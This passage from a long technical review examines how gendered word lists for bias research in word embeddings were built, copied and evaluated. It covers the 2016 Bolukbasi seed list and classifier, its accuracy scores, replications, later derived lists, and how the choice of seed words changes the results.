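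The researchers may have left them out on principle. They note in their review of earlier work that English treats words like "actor" as the default and marks only the feminine form. If "actor" and "waiter" can refer to a woman, the rule about doubtful words makes them neutral. But "patriarch" cannot easily refer to a woman, and the principle doesn't explain why "salesman", "congressman" and "handyman" are on the list while "policeman" is not.

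A simpler explanation is that the outcome depended on how WordNet words its definitions. "Actress" is hard to define without "woman" or "female", whereas "actor" can be defined as a performer and "policeman" as a member of a police force. This may also explain why "mum" is missing, even though the list includes British words for men such as "bloke", "chap" and "lad". A dictionary will explain "bloke" with "man", which is one of the 14 search words, but may explain "mum" with "mother", which is not. Someone evidently added "mom" back to the list but overlooked "mum".

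The list is also inconsistent about plurals. It has "grandmothers" but not "grandfathers", "chairman" but not "chairmen", and "guy" but not "guys". The omission of "guys" may be deliberate, since many speakers use it to address mixed groups, but the researchers do not discuss it.

### How the classifier extended the list

The 218 words cover only the filtered vocabulary. The whole embedding has 3 million entries, including capitalised words, names, long phrases and misspellings. To cover the rest, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a program that learns to sort points into two groups by finding a flat boundary between them.

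Each word is a point with its 300 numbers as coordinates. The program receives points with known labels, here 218 gender-specific words and 26,159 neutral ones, and looks for the boundary that separates the two groups with the widest gap on either side. The points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. If no boundary separates the groups cleanly, the program allows some points on the wrong side and balances a penalty for each one against the width of the gap.

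Once the program has its boundary, sorting a new word takes a single sum. It multiplies each of the word's numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and adds a constant. A positive total means gender-specific. Suppose words had only two numbers, and the program had learned the weights 3 and −1 and the constant −0.9. These invented words would score as follows:

- aunt (0.80, 0.60): 3 × 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.9 = 0.90, gender-specific
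- teenager (0.60, 0.80): 3 × 0.60 − 0.80 − 0.9 = 0.10, gender-specific, but only just
- nurse (0.28, 0.96): 3 × 0.28 − 0.96 − 0.9 = −1.02, neutral

The gender direction puts "aunt" and "uncle" at opposite ends, but the classifier has to put them on the same side of this boundary because both are gendered.

The real program made this mistake with "teenager". According to Responsibly's *Demo*, its classifier wrongly labelled the word as gender-specific, so the correction left the word's gender leaning in place.

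The researchers ran the trained classifier on the roughly 2.97 million entries outside the filtered vocabulary. It flagged 6,231 of them, about one in 480, and with the original 218 these make up the 6,449 gender-specific words that the paper reports. By this account, the researchers did not apply the classifier to the 26,377 words it had been trained on, so a common word they had left out of the original 218, such as "mums" or "waiter", stayed neutral regardless of its vector.

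### What the scores mean

Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the classifier had an accuracy of well over 99 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 95.12 per cent and an F-score of 0.627 in tenfold cross-validation. They split the labelled words into ten parts with the same proportion of gendered words in each, trained the classifier on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

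Plain accuracy is almost useless as a measure here. Of the 26,377 words, 26,159 are labelled neutral, so a program that calls every word neutral is right 99.2 per cent of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of gendered words and the share of neutral words that the classifier gets right. The program that calls everything neutral scores 50 per cent on this measure. To aim for high balanced accuracy, the researchers changed the training to give each gendered word about 120 times the weight of a neutral one, so that the two groups counted equally.

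The F-score ignores correctly sorted neutral words and combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. The 0.627 comes from the classifier with ordinary weights, and the 95.12 per cent comes from a different classifier.

The study doesn't give precision or recall for either version. The table below illustrates what they would be for three simple cases applied to the 26,377 words.

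| Illustrative classifier | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every word neutral | 99.2% | 50% | none flagged | 0% | 0 |
| Finds 137 of the 218 gendered words and flags 81 neutral ones | 99.4% | 81% | 63% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Sorts 95.12% of each group correctly | 95.1% | 95.1% | 14% | 95% | 0.24 |

In the last row, a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time on both groups finds 207 of the 218 gendered words, but it also flags about 1,277 of the 26,159 neutral words. Only 207 of its 1,484 flagged words are truly gendered, because neutral words outnumber gendered ones by 120 to 1.

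The 95 per cent figure is therefore no guide to the quality of the long list. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of neutral entries would have picked out some 145,000 from the rest of the embedding, but the study's classifier flagged only 6,231. The long list must come from the classifier with ordinary weights, so the score that applies to it is 0.627. The researchers give that score a margin of 0.102 either way, and each of the ten test parts contained only about 22 gendered words, so a few mistakes could change the result considerably.

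There are two more reasons to treat the scores with caution. They measure agreement with the researchers' own 218 choices, so flagging "waiter" or "mums" during testing counted as an error, and some of the errors may be improvements. The scores also come from common lower-case words, while the classifier had to sort the rarer, messier entries in the other 99 per cent of the embedding. The study reports no check of the classifier's precision on those entries.

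### Two attempts to repeat it

Ellis, Polanco and colleagues, then students at Carleton College in Minnesota, rebuilt the long list in *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*. They used the same embedding, the same 218 words and the same kind of classifier, trained on the first 27,000 words. Their program produced 6,399 gender-specific words, 50 fewer than the original.

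The two lists are closer in length than in content. Of the students' words, 88 per cent were also on the original list, but 749 of the original words were missing from theirs. The students give this as 10 per cent of the original list, but 749 is nearer 12 per cent of 6,449. They attribute the differences to how the program starts its search for the boundary, which would affect words close to the boundary. Their slightly different training vocabulary could have had the same effect.

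Both lists also contained nonsense. Ellis and colleagues found "Senate Permanent Subcommittee" on the original and "guh" on their own. Ethayarajh and colleagues had picked out similar entries, "Au_Lait" and "wolf_cub", from the extended list. The replication produced broadly the same list as the original. But about one entry in eight changes when someone else runs the program, so the presence of a rare word on either version is weak evidence that the word is gendered.

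Vera, a computer science student at Stanford, had less success training the same kind of classifier on a different embedding, GloVe. Vera used the 218 words as examples and varied the size of the training set. Plain accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent throughout, but the cross-validation score fell steeply.

| Words in the training set | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7998 |
| 7,500 | 0.6998 |
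| 10,000 | 0.6597 |
| 20,000 | 0.4998 |
| 100,000 | 0.4998 |

Vera compares these figures with the 2016 study's 0.627 and treats the first as an improvement. Judging by the digits, Vera's scores and the 2016 score seem to be different measures. If Vera averaged the F-scores for neutral and gendered words, a classifier that labelled every word neutral would get 0.4998, from almost 1 for the neutral words and 0 for the gendered ones. The 0.7998 would then correspond to an F-score of about 0.6 for the gendered words alone, slightly below the 2016 figure.

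Vera then used a classifier to look for new gendered words. Of the 11 successes named, nine were already among the 218, including "macho", "dude" and "mommy". The 2016 researchers had left out the other two, "guys" and "gunman". The classifier also flagged "kid", "somebody", "politician" and "cop", and the last two are the kind of word the correction is meant to neutralise. A classifier that learns from word vectors can learn gender stereotypes along with meanings.

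### The published files

"The Bolukbasi list" can refer to any of several files from the study, each with a different purpose. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published the first four below with their code. The fifth comes from the copy of the study's data in the Responsibly toolkit.

| File | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Seed list | 218 gender-specific words | Examples for the classifier |
| Full list | 1,441 gender-specific words | Words that the correction leaves alone |
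| Definitional pairs | 10 female-male pairs | Computing the gender direction |
| Equalise pairs | Female-male pairs collected from online workers | Words that the correction sets at equal distances from neutral ones |
| Professions | Occupations, both gendered and neutral | Measuring bias |

The professions file is the most likely to mislead. It lists both gendered and gender-neutral occupations, so a word's presence there does not mean it is gendered. A separate version lists the neutral ones.

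The full list has 1,441 words, not the 6,449 in the paper, and the page that accompanies the files does not explain the difference. The best clue is a comment in the code of the Responsibly toolkit, which attributes the short list to training on only part of the embedding. However, the toolkit's demonstration page describes the list as covering the whole vocabulary.

Other details also point to a separate run. The published command for rebuilding the list includes the number 50,000, which Vera takes to be the number of training words, but the paper describes training on 26,377. "Teenager" was in the filtered vocabulary, where by the paper's account only the 218 hand-picked words could count as gendered, yet it is marked as gender-specific in Responsibly, which loads the published files. The researchers probably made the released list with different settings from those they describe, so anyone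 who cites it should give the figure of 1,441.

A shorter list can miss some forms of its words in the full embedding, which has separate entries for "aunt", "Aunt" and "AUNT". To cover these, Responsibly adds the lower-case, upper-case and title-case forms of every listed word, but the capitalised forms of ordinary words are often names. For example, the 218-word list includes "bulls", and the expanded list therefore includes "Bulls". The corrected embedding in the demonstration then yields the analogy "she is to Cavaliers as he is to Bulls", which pairs two basketball teams.

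To check the ten definitional pairs, the researchers asked online workers to write down words that are male or female by definition. They took the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender and tested whether each word's vector was closer to the correct member of a pair. "Herself-himself" and "daughter-son" were 93 per cent accurate, and "Mary-John" was the least accurate at 75 per cent. The workers had a looser idea of a gendered word than the researchers did. Their instructions gave "menswear" as an example of a word associated with men by definition, but the researchers left clothing off their own list.

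The equalise pairs include some odd matches, which Responsibly's demonstration shows in use. "Fella" goes with "granny", "Catholic priest" with "nun", and "gelding", a castrated horse, with "mare". "Monastery" goes with "convent", and here the correction adds gender instead of removing it. "Monastery" began at 0.01, almost neutral, on a scale where "he" ends up at −0.44 and "she" at 0.44. Equalising moved it to −0.42, nearly as male as "he".

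The correction put "husbands" on the female side and "wives" on the male side. Both began on the female side, perhaps because writers mention husbands mostly when they write about wives, and "husbands" was further over, at 0.26 against 0.08 for "wives". The equalising formula does not depend on which word in a pair is masculine. It moves whichever leans further towards "she" to the female side and the other to the male side, which left "husbands" at 0.40 and "wives" at −0.40. The same happened to "ex boyfriend" and "ex girlfriend". The reversal also appears in the 2016 paper, where the pairs generated after correction include "she is to husbands as he is to wives". Seven of the ten workers accepted this as an appropriate analogy, presumably because they were thinking of who marries whom.

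## Where do later lists come from, and what did they inherit?

Many later lists are based on the 2016 files. Some researchers copied the files unchanged, some added missing counterparts, and others used the 218 words as the start of a longer list. A few teams started over, using pronoun counts, dictionary definitions or the neighbours of known words in an embedding. Copied lists keep the original mistakes and often contain new ones, and lists built with the newer methods have other mistakes.

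### Copies of the 2016 files

The Responsibly toolkit includes the 2016 files, and WEFE, another Python package for measuring bias in embeddings, has a function that loads them. Researchers also copy the lists into their own papers. *OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared a new correction method with older ones, including the 2016 method, which needs the 2016 lists to run. Its supplement includes the versions used, so anyone can check them word by word against the originals.

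Their version of the seed list has 189 words instead of 218. They left out all 13 phrases, such as "estranged wife", and 15 words that they used in test sentences, such as "gentleman" and "matriarch". The other missing word is "he", though "she" is still there, so someone who used the printed list to count pronouns would miss most of the male ones. The copy also keeps the original mistakes, including "deer", "lion", "viagra" and "monastery".

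The supplement also prints 42 of the pairs that the 2016 method sets at equal distances from neutral words. "Fella" still goes with "granny". Every pair puts the male word first except "wives-husbands". The order doesn't affect the correction, but anyone who split the pairs into two columns would list "wives" as male. The 2016 file matches "Catholic priest" with "nun", but the supplement has only "priest", which is a worse match because many priests are not Catholic and some are women.

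Dev and colleagues used a list of 1,425 words for a different correction method, iterative nullspace projection. This method removes the gender direction from every word not on the list, trains a classifier to find the gender information that remains, removes that too, and repeats this 35 times. The list comes from a file in the method's code, minus the words in the test sentences. The full list released with the 2016 study has 1,441 words, which is 16 more, and the test sentences use exactly 16 gendered words, so the file is very probably the 2016 list.

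Dev and colleagues tested the effect of a gap in such a list. They took words such as "brother" and "sister", along with 700 male and 700 female first names, and scored how strongly the embedding linked each group of words to names of the same gender. The score was 1.874 before any correction. It fell to 1.389 when they removed the gender direction from every word, and to 0.822 with the 2016 method, which is supposed to protect gendered words. Dev and colleagues point out that the lists contain only some names. The 2016 method removes the gender direction from every unlisted name, and that direction is the only difference between equalised words such as "brother" and "sister".

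### A list with the wrong label

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) reprints the profession list from the 2016 study as words to test for bias. The list includes "actress", "alderman", "businesswoman" and "congressman", which are gendered by definition. It also includes "confesses", which is a verb.

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses profession titles from the same study and describes them all as neutral by definition. That description is true of the separate file of neutral professions, which the paper may have used, but not of the list reprinted in 2021. A reader who relied on the description and downloaded the longer file would treat "congressman" as neutral.

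### Adding counterparts

A program that swaps "aunt" for "uncle" needs paired words, but the 218-word list is missing many counterparts. *MisgenderMender* used GPT-4 to supply them.

1. They kept the single-word entries from the 2016 list and asked GPT-4 whether each was feminine or masculine.
2. They asked for the masculine equivalent of each feminine word. If the answer was also on the 2016 list, they paired the two.
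3. They asked for a feminine equivalent of each masculine word still without a partner.
4. They asked for a neutral term for each pair, and deleted any row in which the neutral term was the same as the masculine one.

The prompt in the first step allowed GPT-4 to answer only "feminine" or "masculine", so it could not classify "deer" as neither. The later steps may have removed some neutral words like this, since the researchers discarded any answer that was not a clear single word. The deletions in the last step can also remove useful entries. If GPT-4 gave "hero" as the neutral term for "heroine" and "hero", the whole row would disappear, although an editor might well want to look up "heroine".

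Zhao and colleagues made separate male and female lists to train an embedding designed to store gender in one number of each vector and keep it out of the others. They sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words using WordNet, the same dictionary that the 2016 study used. Kai-Wei Chang worked on both studies. Gonen and Goldberg later tested the embedding and found that much of the bias remained.

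"Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings" (2018) criticised the 2016 method because its classifier's mistakes carry through to the corrected embedding. The 2018 method has no classifier, but it still depends on a word list. Its test has 440 questions, each asking which of four pairs is most like "he-she". One option is a true gender pair such as "waiter-waitress", one is a stereotype such as "doctor-nurse", and two are unrelated to gender, such as "cup-lid". In forty of the questions, the true gender pair is one of two that were not on the training list.

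| Embedding | Correct, all 440 questions | Correct, 40 questions with unlisted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, uncorrected | 80.2% | 57.5% |
| GloVe with the 2016 correction | 84.1% | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 97.7% | 75% |

Both corrected embeddings did much worse on the unlisted pairs than on the listed ones, and the 2016 correction made GloVe worse at the unlisted pairs. This is weak evidence, because the forty questions were built from only two pairs, which were also harder for the uncorrected embedding.

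Other lists passed through several papers. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) took its words from a longer list that Kaneko and Bollegala used in 2021, and kept only those that its language model reads as a single unit. The female list includes "dowry", "convent", "feminism", "estrogen" and "filly", which are all on the 2016 seed list, and "cow", which is not. It also contains "lady" and "ladies" four times each.

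The repeated words are probably left over from pairing. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) also prints "lady" four times, with a note that some words recur because they have several counterparts. "Bride" appears twice because it goes with both "bridegroom" and "groom". The repetition does no harm in a list of pairs, but if someone separates the columns and averages the vectors in one of them, "lady" will have four times the weight of "aunt".

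Pairing can also turn ordinary nouns into masculine ones. *Does Gender Matter?* (2019), a study of fairness in dialogue systems, pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "governor" with "matron". Dev and colleagues also put "governor" and "matron" in the same position in two lists of 59 words, which they describe as male and female by definition. Their male list includes "poet", "hunter", "murderer" and "millionaire" because the female list has "poetess", "huntress", "murderess" and "millionairess". Using such a list to count men would count every poet as a man. These pairs probably come from the kind of word list written for learners of English. Cao and Daumé used lists of this kind too, as did Bartl and Leavy.

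*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) mistakenly puts "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones in its lists for both text collections it used. The longer list has "Husband" and "husbands" on the male side and "Wife" and "wives" on the female side, so only the lower-case singular forms are swapped. The 2016 file swaps the plurals instead, so this mistake is probably new rather than inherited.

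### Counting pronouns

Ten years before the 2016 study, Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin's *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution* (2006) included a method for finding the gender of nouns. According to Bartl and Leavy, the pair used the gendered pronouns found in the context of each noun to build a large dataset of probabilities. In 2009 Bergsma, Lin and Randy Goebel used those probabilities to choose training examples for a program that also uses a noun's context and form.

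Counting pronouns avoids sorting words by hand, and the results suit a program that predicts which noun "she" refers to, but they are much less suitable for a gendered word list. Suppose writers refer to a landlady as "she" 97 times in 100 and to a nurse 91 times in 100. A cut-off of 90 counts both words as feminine. A cut-off of 95 separates them, but it would fail on a collection of text in which nearly every nurse is a woman. Bartl and Leavy also object that the count reflects who does a job, or who people expect to do it, rather than what the word means.

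### Looking words up in dictionaries

Bartl and Leavy's own program uses dictionary definitions, which usually explain a gendered word with a more basic one, such as "nun" with "woman". The 2016 team had searched WordNet for similar clues, but the newer program uses three dictionaries and assigns genders without a person checking each word.

1. If a word ends in "-man" or "-boy", label it masculine, and if it ends in "-woman" or "-girl", label it feminine. The program makes exceptions for words such as "human".
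2. Otherwise, take the first four definitions in Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and WordNet, and keep the first 20 words of each.
3. In each dictionary's definitions, count the masculine words man, male, husband, son and father, and the feminine words woman, female, wife, daughter and mother.
4. Give the word the gender with the higher count, or call it neutral if the counts are equal.
5. Take a majority vote of the three dictionaries.

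The first step deals with words like "businessman", which WordNet defines as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business". The fourth step causes some of the errors. WordNet's first definition of "crew" mentions "men and women", and its fourth, for a racing boat, mentions only "men", so "crew" comes out masculine, with two masculine words to one feminine. The definition of "widow" mentions a "woman" and her "husband", which cancel out, so the word is neutral by WordNet's definition.

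The program correctly labelled 87 per cent of a reference list of 134 words, of which 53 are masculine, 53 feminine and 28 neutral. It mislabelled 11 masculine and four feminine words as neutral, and could not find "single person" or "child-in-law" in any dictionary. The score is probably a little high, because Bartl and Leavy also used this list to choose the settings, such as four definitions and 20 words.

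The team then collected 12,643 nouns from 1,000 random Wikipedia articles. That was too many to label by hand, so they took the 515 that at least one dictionary had marked as gendered, and members of the team decided the correct label for each. The program's labels matched theirs 84 per cent of the time.

| Source of the label | Accuracy on the 134-word list | Accuracy on the 515 Wikipedia nouns |
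|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 83% | 63% |
| Dictionary.com | 87% | 61% |
| Merriam-Webster | 77% | 82% |
| Vote of all three | 87% | 84% |

The team judged 310 of the 515 nouns to be neutral, so a program that called every noun neutral would have scored 60 per cent. WordNet alone did barely better. Any list built from WordNet may therefore be unreliable unless it is carefully checked by hand, and both the 2016 list and Zhao and colleagues' lists started from WordNet.

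The 84 per cent doesn't show how many gendered words the program misses in ordinary text, because the sample contains only nouns that at least one of the three dictionaries had marked. It leaves out any gendered noun that all three treated as neutral. Bartl and Leavy give "pope" as an example of a word that the program wrongly called neutral, because dictionary writers may assume that readers already know popes are men.

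Most of the errors on the Wikipedia nouns were the opposite kind, in which the program wrongly labeled words as gendered. Besides "soprano" and "nurse", it labeled "bikini", "patriarchy" and "testes" this way. Dictionary definitions of these words mention men or women, but the words do not identify a person as either. The 2016 researchers removed most such words by hand.

### Searching near known words

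In *Gender Bias in Text*, Doughman and Khreich (2022) set out to list terms that mark a person's sex unnecessarily, such as "chairman" and "cameraman". They began with 86 terms from a United Nations guide to gender-sensitive language and found the 100 nearest words to each in word2vec embeddings, which gave 8,600 candidates. The number of distinct words was probably lower than the 8,600 they report, since that figure is exactly 86 × 100 and terms as similar as "salesman" and "businessman" must share some neighbours.

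They then kept only candidates that contained a gendered string such as "man", and an annotator checked the rest. The list grew from 86 terms to 145. The string filter is crude. A filter for "man" alone would drop "stewardess" and keep "manager" until the annotator removed it. The study doesn't measure how many of the 145 terms belong on the list or how many terms are missing.

Nearest neighbours are useful for suggesting words, but they are no better than pronoun counts at showing that a word is gendered by meaning, so the method needs a filter and a final human review.

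Doughman and Khreich also searched Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, for new words such as "man-bread". About 25,000 of its two million entries contained a gendered string. They dropped those with fewer than 100 up-votes, which left about 2,500, and labelled these by hand to get about 500. One of their printed examples, "man-sip", has only 14 up-votes and should have been dropped.

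### Building a list by hand

In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) wanted to make a masculine and a feminine version of each film review by replacing all its gendered words, and see whether a program that rates reviews would score the two versions differently. They started with the 218 words from 2016, removed the animal words, and added terms from the reviews and other sources, for a total of 685.

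When a word had several counterparts, as "lady" has "lord" and "gentleman", they chose the most likely one or picked one at random. They used a counterpart even if it was rare, so "feminism" became "masculism". Some replacements go only one way. "Lesbian" becomes "gay" in the male version, but "gay" stays as it is in the female version.

The longer list is not much more useful for finding words in the reviews. Of its 685 terms, 221 never occur there, and only 281 occur at least ten times. "Beard", "barbershop" and "monastery" remain from the 2016 list. The additions include "traitor", "tailor", "sculptor" and "ambassador", which are masculine only if one assumes a woman would be called a "traitress" or an "ambassadress".

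"Count" is a more serious problem. It occurs 932 times, and that total must include the verb, because the researchers converted all the text to lower case. "Countess" is also on the list, and if the two form a pair, the phrase "does not count" in a review would become "does not countess" in the female version.

Newer lists have similar gaps. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* sorts its words into categories such as family, royalty and occupations, which makes missing words easier to spot. But the masculine family terms include "father", "dad" and "grandfather" without their plurals, and the list has "playboys" twice, one of which was probably meant to be "playboy".

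### Asking people to rate words

Another way to make a list is to ask people how masculine or feminine words seem. A dictionary of 124 terms that Roberts and Utych published in 2019 draws on ratings by 175 online workers, who rated words from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Words scoring 3 or less counted as feminine and those scoring 5 or more as masculine. In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) used this dictionary and compared it with 79 terms that another team had assembled by hand to study job advertisements.

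Most of these words, such as "athletic" and "sincere", are associated with a gender but not defined by it, although the crowd-rated dictionary also includes "man" and "woman". In a collection of requests to voice assistants, 54 per cent of the matches from the crowd-rated dictionary were masculine, compared with 15 per cent of those from the hand-made one.

In a collection of conversations about films, "kind" made up 3,801 of the 4,237 feminine matches from the hand-made dictionary. Many of these were probably questions like "What kind of films do you like?" After Seaborn and colleagues removed such ambiguous words from both dictionaries, the masculine share of matches in the voice-assistant requests rose from 41 to 82 per cent, though only 66 matches were left.

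### The methods side by side

| List or method | Source | Size | Categories | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, seed list | WordNet definitions, then selection by hand | 218 entries | Gender-specific only | Includes "deer" and "viagra"; lacks many counterparts |
| Dev and colleagues, copy of the seed list | The 2016 list | 189 words | Gender-specific only | The same errors; also lacks "he" |
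| *MisgenderMender* | Single words from the 2016 list, with GPT-4 | Not stated | Feminine, masculine, neutral | GPT-4 could not answer "neither" |
| Bergsma and Lin | Pronouns in the context of each noun | A large set of nouns | Probabilities | Confuses meaning with who does a job |
| Bartl and Leavy | Three dictionaries | Any noun they define | Feminine, masculine, neutral | "Crew" masculine, "soprano" feminine |
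| Doughman and Khreich | United Nations guide and embedding neighbours | 145 terms, plus about 500 slang words | Terms to avoid | Crude string filter; no accuracy figure |
| Jentzsch and Turan | The 2016 list and additions by hand | 685 terms | Feminine, masculine | 221 terms never occur; includes "tailor" and "count" |
| Roberts and Utych | Ratings by online workers | 124 terms | Feminine, masculine | Mostly associations, not meanings |

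Only Bartl and Leavy compare their labels with a separate set of human judgements. Their program is the best source of first suggestions for a new table, provided that someone reviews the words it marks as gendered. The hand-made lists are better for common family words and titles, where their errors are few and easy to see.

### How much the choice of list changes a result

Jentzsch and Turan ran their film-review experiment with a list of five pronoun pairs, a list of 17 pairs made up mostly of family words, and the full list. The gap between the ratings of the male and female versions almost always grew with the length of the list. They take this as a sign that most gendered words carry some bias. But a longer list also changes more words in each review, and that alone could widen the gap.

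The choice of list sometimes reversed the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program based on the larger version of BERT rated the female versions higher by an average of 0.0016 when only the pronouns changed, and by 0.0032 with the 17 pairs. With the full list, it rated the male versions higher by 0.0009. All three differences are tiny but statistically significant, according to the study. A researcher who used only one list would have reported a bias in one direction without seeing that another list reversed it.

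Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, found that the choice of word list also affects how well a correction works. They used lists of gendered words to locate gender in BERT's internal representations and then reduced it. They took example sentences for each word from a mixed-genre text collection, a collection of film reviews and a collection of Reddit discussions. They measured the remaining bias with a standard test on which lower scores mean less bias and BERT originally scored 0.620.

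| Word list | Score with sentences from mixed genres | Score with sentences from film reviews | Score with sentences from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words such as "daughter" and "son" | 0.464 | 0.488 | 0.580 |
| The same with rarer words such as "cowgirls" | 0.386 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| First names such as "Tawsha" | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.612 |

The longer list of gendered words worked better than the short one in all three collections, while first names did well on the mixed-genre collection and worst on the other two. Removing words whose vectors lay far from the rest sometimes helped. On the mixed-genre sentences, the best setting lowered the score for all three lists combined from 0.358 to 0.311.

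Yifei and colleagues also say that an earlier team failed to correct BERT with the same technique because it chose the wrong words. They fixed errors in that team's code too, so the word list may not fully explain the failure.

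## Can a word's position in an embedding show that it is gendered?

Several of the methods described so far use an embedding to suggest gendered words or extend a seed list. That works only if gendered words differ measurably from other words in the embedding. A word's position shows fairly well whether the word leans towards women or men, but much less clearly whether the lean comes from its meaning, as with "aunt", or from the contexts people use it in, as with "nurse".

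### Sorting female words from male ones

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their ten definitional pairs both on words that online workers considered gendered by definition and on 100 words the workers considered stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". They checked whether each word lay closer to "she" or to "he".

| Pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on stereotyped words |
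|---|---|---|
| daughter-son | 93% | 91% |
| herself-himself | 93% | 89% |
| she-he | 92% | 89% |
| mother-father | 91% | 85% |
| woman-man | 90% | 83% |
| girl-boy | 90% | 86% |
| gal-guy | 85% | 85% |
| her-his | 84% | 87% |
| female-male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary-John | 75% | 87% |

The pairs average 88 per cent on words gendered by definition (first column) and 86 per cent on stereotypes (second column), so closeness to "she" does not show that a word has a female meaning. If it did, the pairs would score little better on stereotypes than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. She-he scores only three points higher on words gendered by definition than on stereotypes. Mary-John scores 12 points higher on stereotypes, perhaps because the vector of a first name mostly reflects what people with that name do.

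The test also leaves out the harder task of telling gendered words from neutral ones. Every word in it was either female or male, and the program had to choose one of the two, so it would have called "table" female or male as well. The 92 per cent therefore measures only how well the program sorted female words from male ones, and the study has no matching figure for using closeness to do the harder task.

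### Why meaning and association look alike

Training moves "aunt" towards "she" because an aunt is a woman, and it moves "nurse" the same way because most of the nurses people write about are women, but the finished vectors do not record the reason. Choosing only words that lean strongly towards one gender does not help, because a strong stereotype can produce as strong a lean as a definition.

Some words fall on the wrong side of the gender direction for their meaning. In the 2016 embedding, "male" is on the female side, though not as far as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that this is because of phrases such as "male nurse".

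Words that have nothing to do with people also lean towards one gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) examined 40,000 single words and 67,000 longer expressions across billions of words and millions of images. It found that the more abstract a concept was, the more closely it was associated with men, and that this pattern appeared in languages around the world. A list of the words most closely associated with men would therefore tend to include abstract words that no dictionary defines as masculine.

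The classifier in the 2016 study can do somewhat better than closeness because it learns from labelled examples of both genders and can give weight to any of the 300 numbers. Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for its gender lean and one for how often it appears in talk about families. These values are invented:

| Word | Lean (female positive, male negative) | Family talk |
|---|---|---|
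| aunt | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| uncle | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| nurse | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| plumber | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| cousin | 0 | 0.7 |

The lean cannot separate "aunt" from "nurse", because both score 0.6. A classifier trained on labels for the first four words would use family talk instead, because it separates those words perfectly. It would then label the neutral word "cousin" as gendered. The real classifiers made the same kind of error with "teenager" and "kid".

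The classifier finds words that resemble its labelled examples. People decided that "aunt" is gendered and "nurse" is not, and the classifier extends such labels to new words imperfectly, with an F-score of 0.627.

### What happens when the seed words change

Measuring a word's gender lean requires choosing seed words to measure it against. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text, and looked at where the lists came from and how much they affect the results.

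Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier bias research, most often from the 2016 study or a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues. Seven took words from the texts under study, six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five used hand-picked words. Three used dictionaries or similar resources, two used words from online workers, and two used population data such as the US census. Some papers used more than one of these sources. Antoniak and Mimno often could not tell why a team had chosen its words. Some lists existed only in program code, and in one case they never found the complete list.

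Some word lists already contain the association they are meant to measure. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any test that uses it to check whether a text links women with housework will find at least some link. Two lists of surnames, one for Black and one for white Americans, share 19 of their 20 names.

In one experiment, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviewers on the book site Goodreads portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar would find either no significant difference between the genres or a large one. One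 of the six lists contains stereotyped occupations such as "nanny" and "receptionist", so some variation is expected, but the other five consist mainly of words such as "woman", "mother" and "actress".

They also measured how far apart a list of female words and a list of male words lie. They used the two lists to find a gender direction, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and compared the two lists' average ranks. A score near 1 means the lists sit at opposite ends of the ranking, and 0 means they are mixed together. In an embedding trained on Wikipedia articles, two lists of eight common words each, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.909. The much longer lists that Zhao and colleagues compiled of words gendered by definition scored only 0.375. Those lists contain rare words such as "sororal" and "manservant", and doubtful pairs such as "menopause" and "andropause". Adding more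 gendered words to a list can therefore make it less useful for measuring gender, even when most of them belong there.

### The shuffled pairs

Antoniak and Mimno's best-known experiment tests the ten definitional pairs. They trained an embedding on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 and computed the gender direction as the 2016 study had. As in that study, one direction accounted for far more of the variation among the pairs than any other. They then shuffled the 20 words, pairing "herself" with "man", "daughter" with "he" and "Mary" with "son". Mother-father and female-male stayed together by chance. After the shuffle, no single direction dominated, although the pattern still differed from that of random words.

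The choice of pair matters because subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels whatever the two words have in common. "She" and "he" are both pronouns and appear in similar sentences, so their difference is mostly gender. "Herself" and "man" also differ in grammar, so their difference includes grammar as well as gender.

The words at the two ends of each line make the effect visible:

| Pairs used | One end | Other end |
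|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | herself, ms, her, she, pregnant | his, himself, syndergaard, baseball, pitching |
| A shuffled version | outcomes, son, father, mother, aunt | md, garcia, hood, male, potentially |

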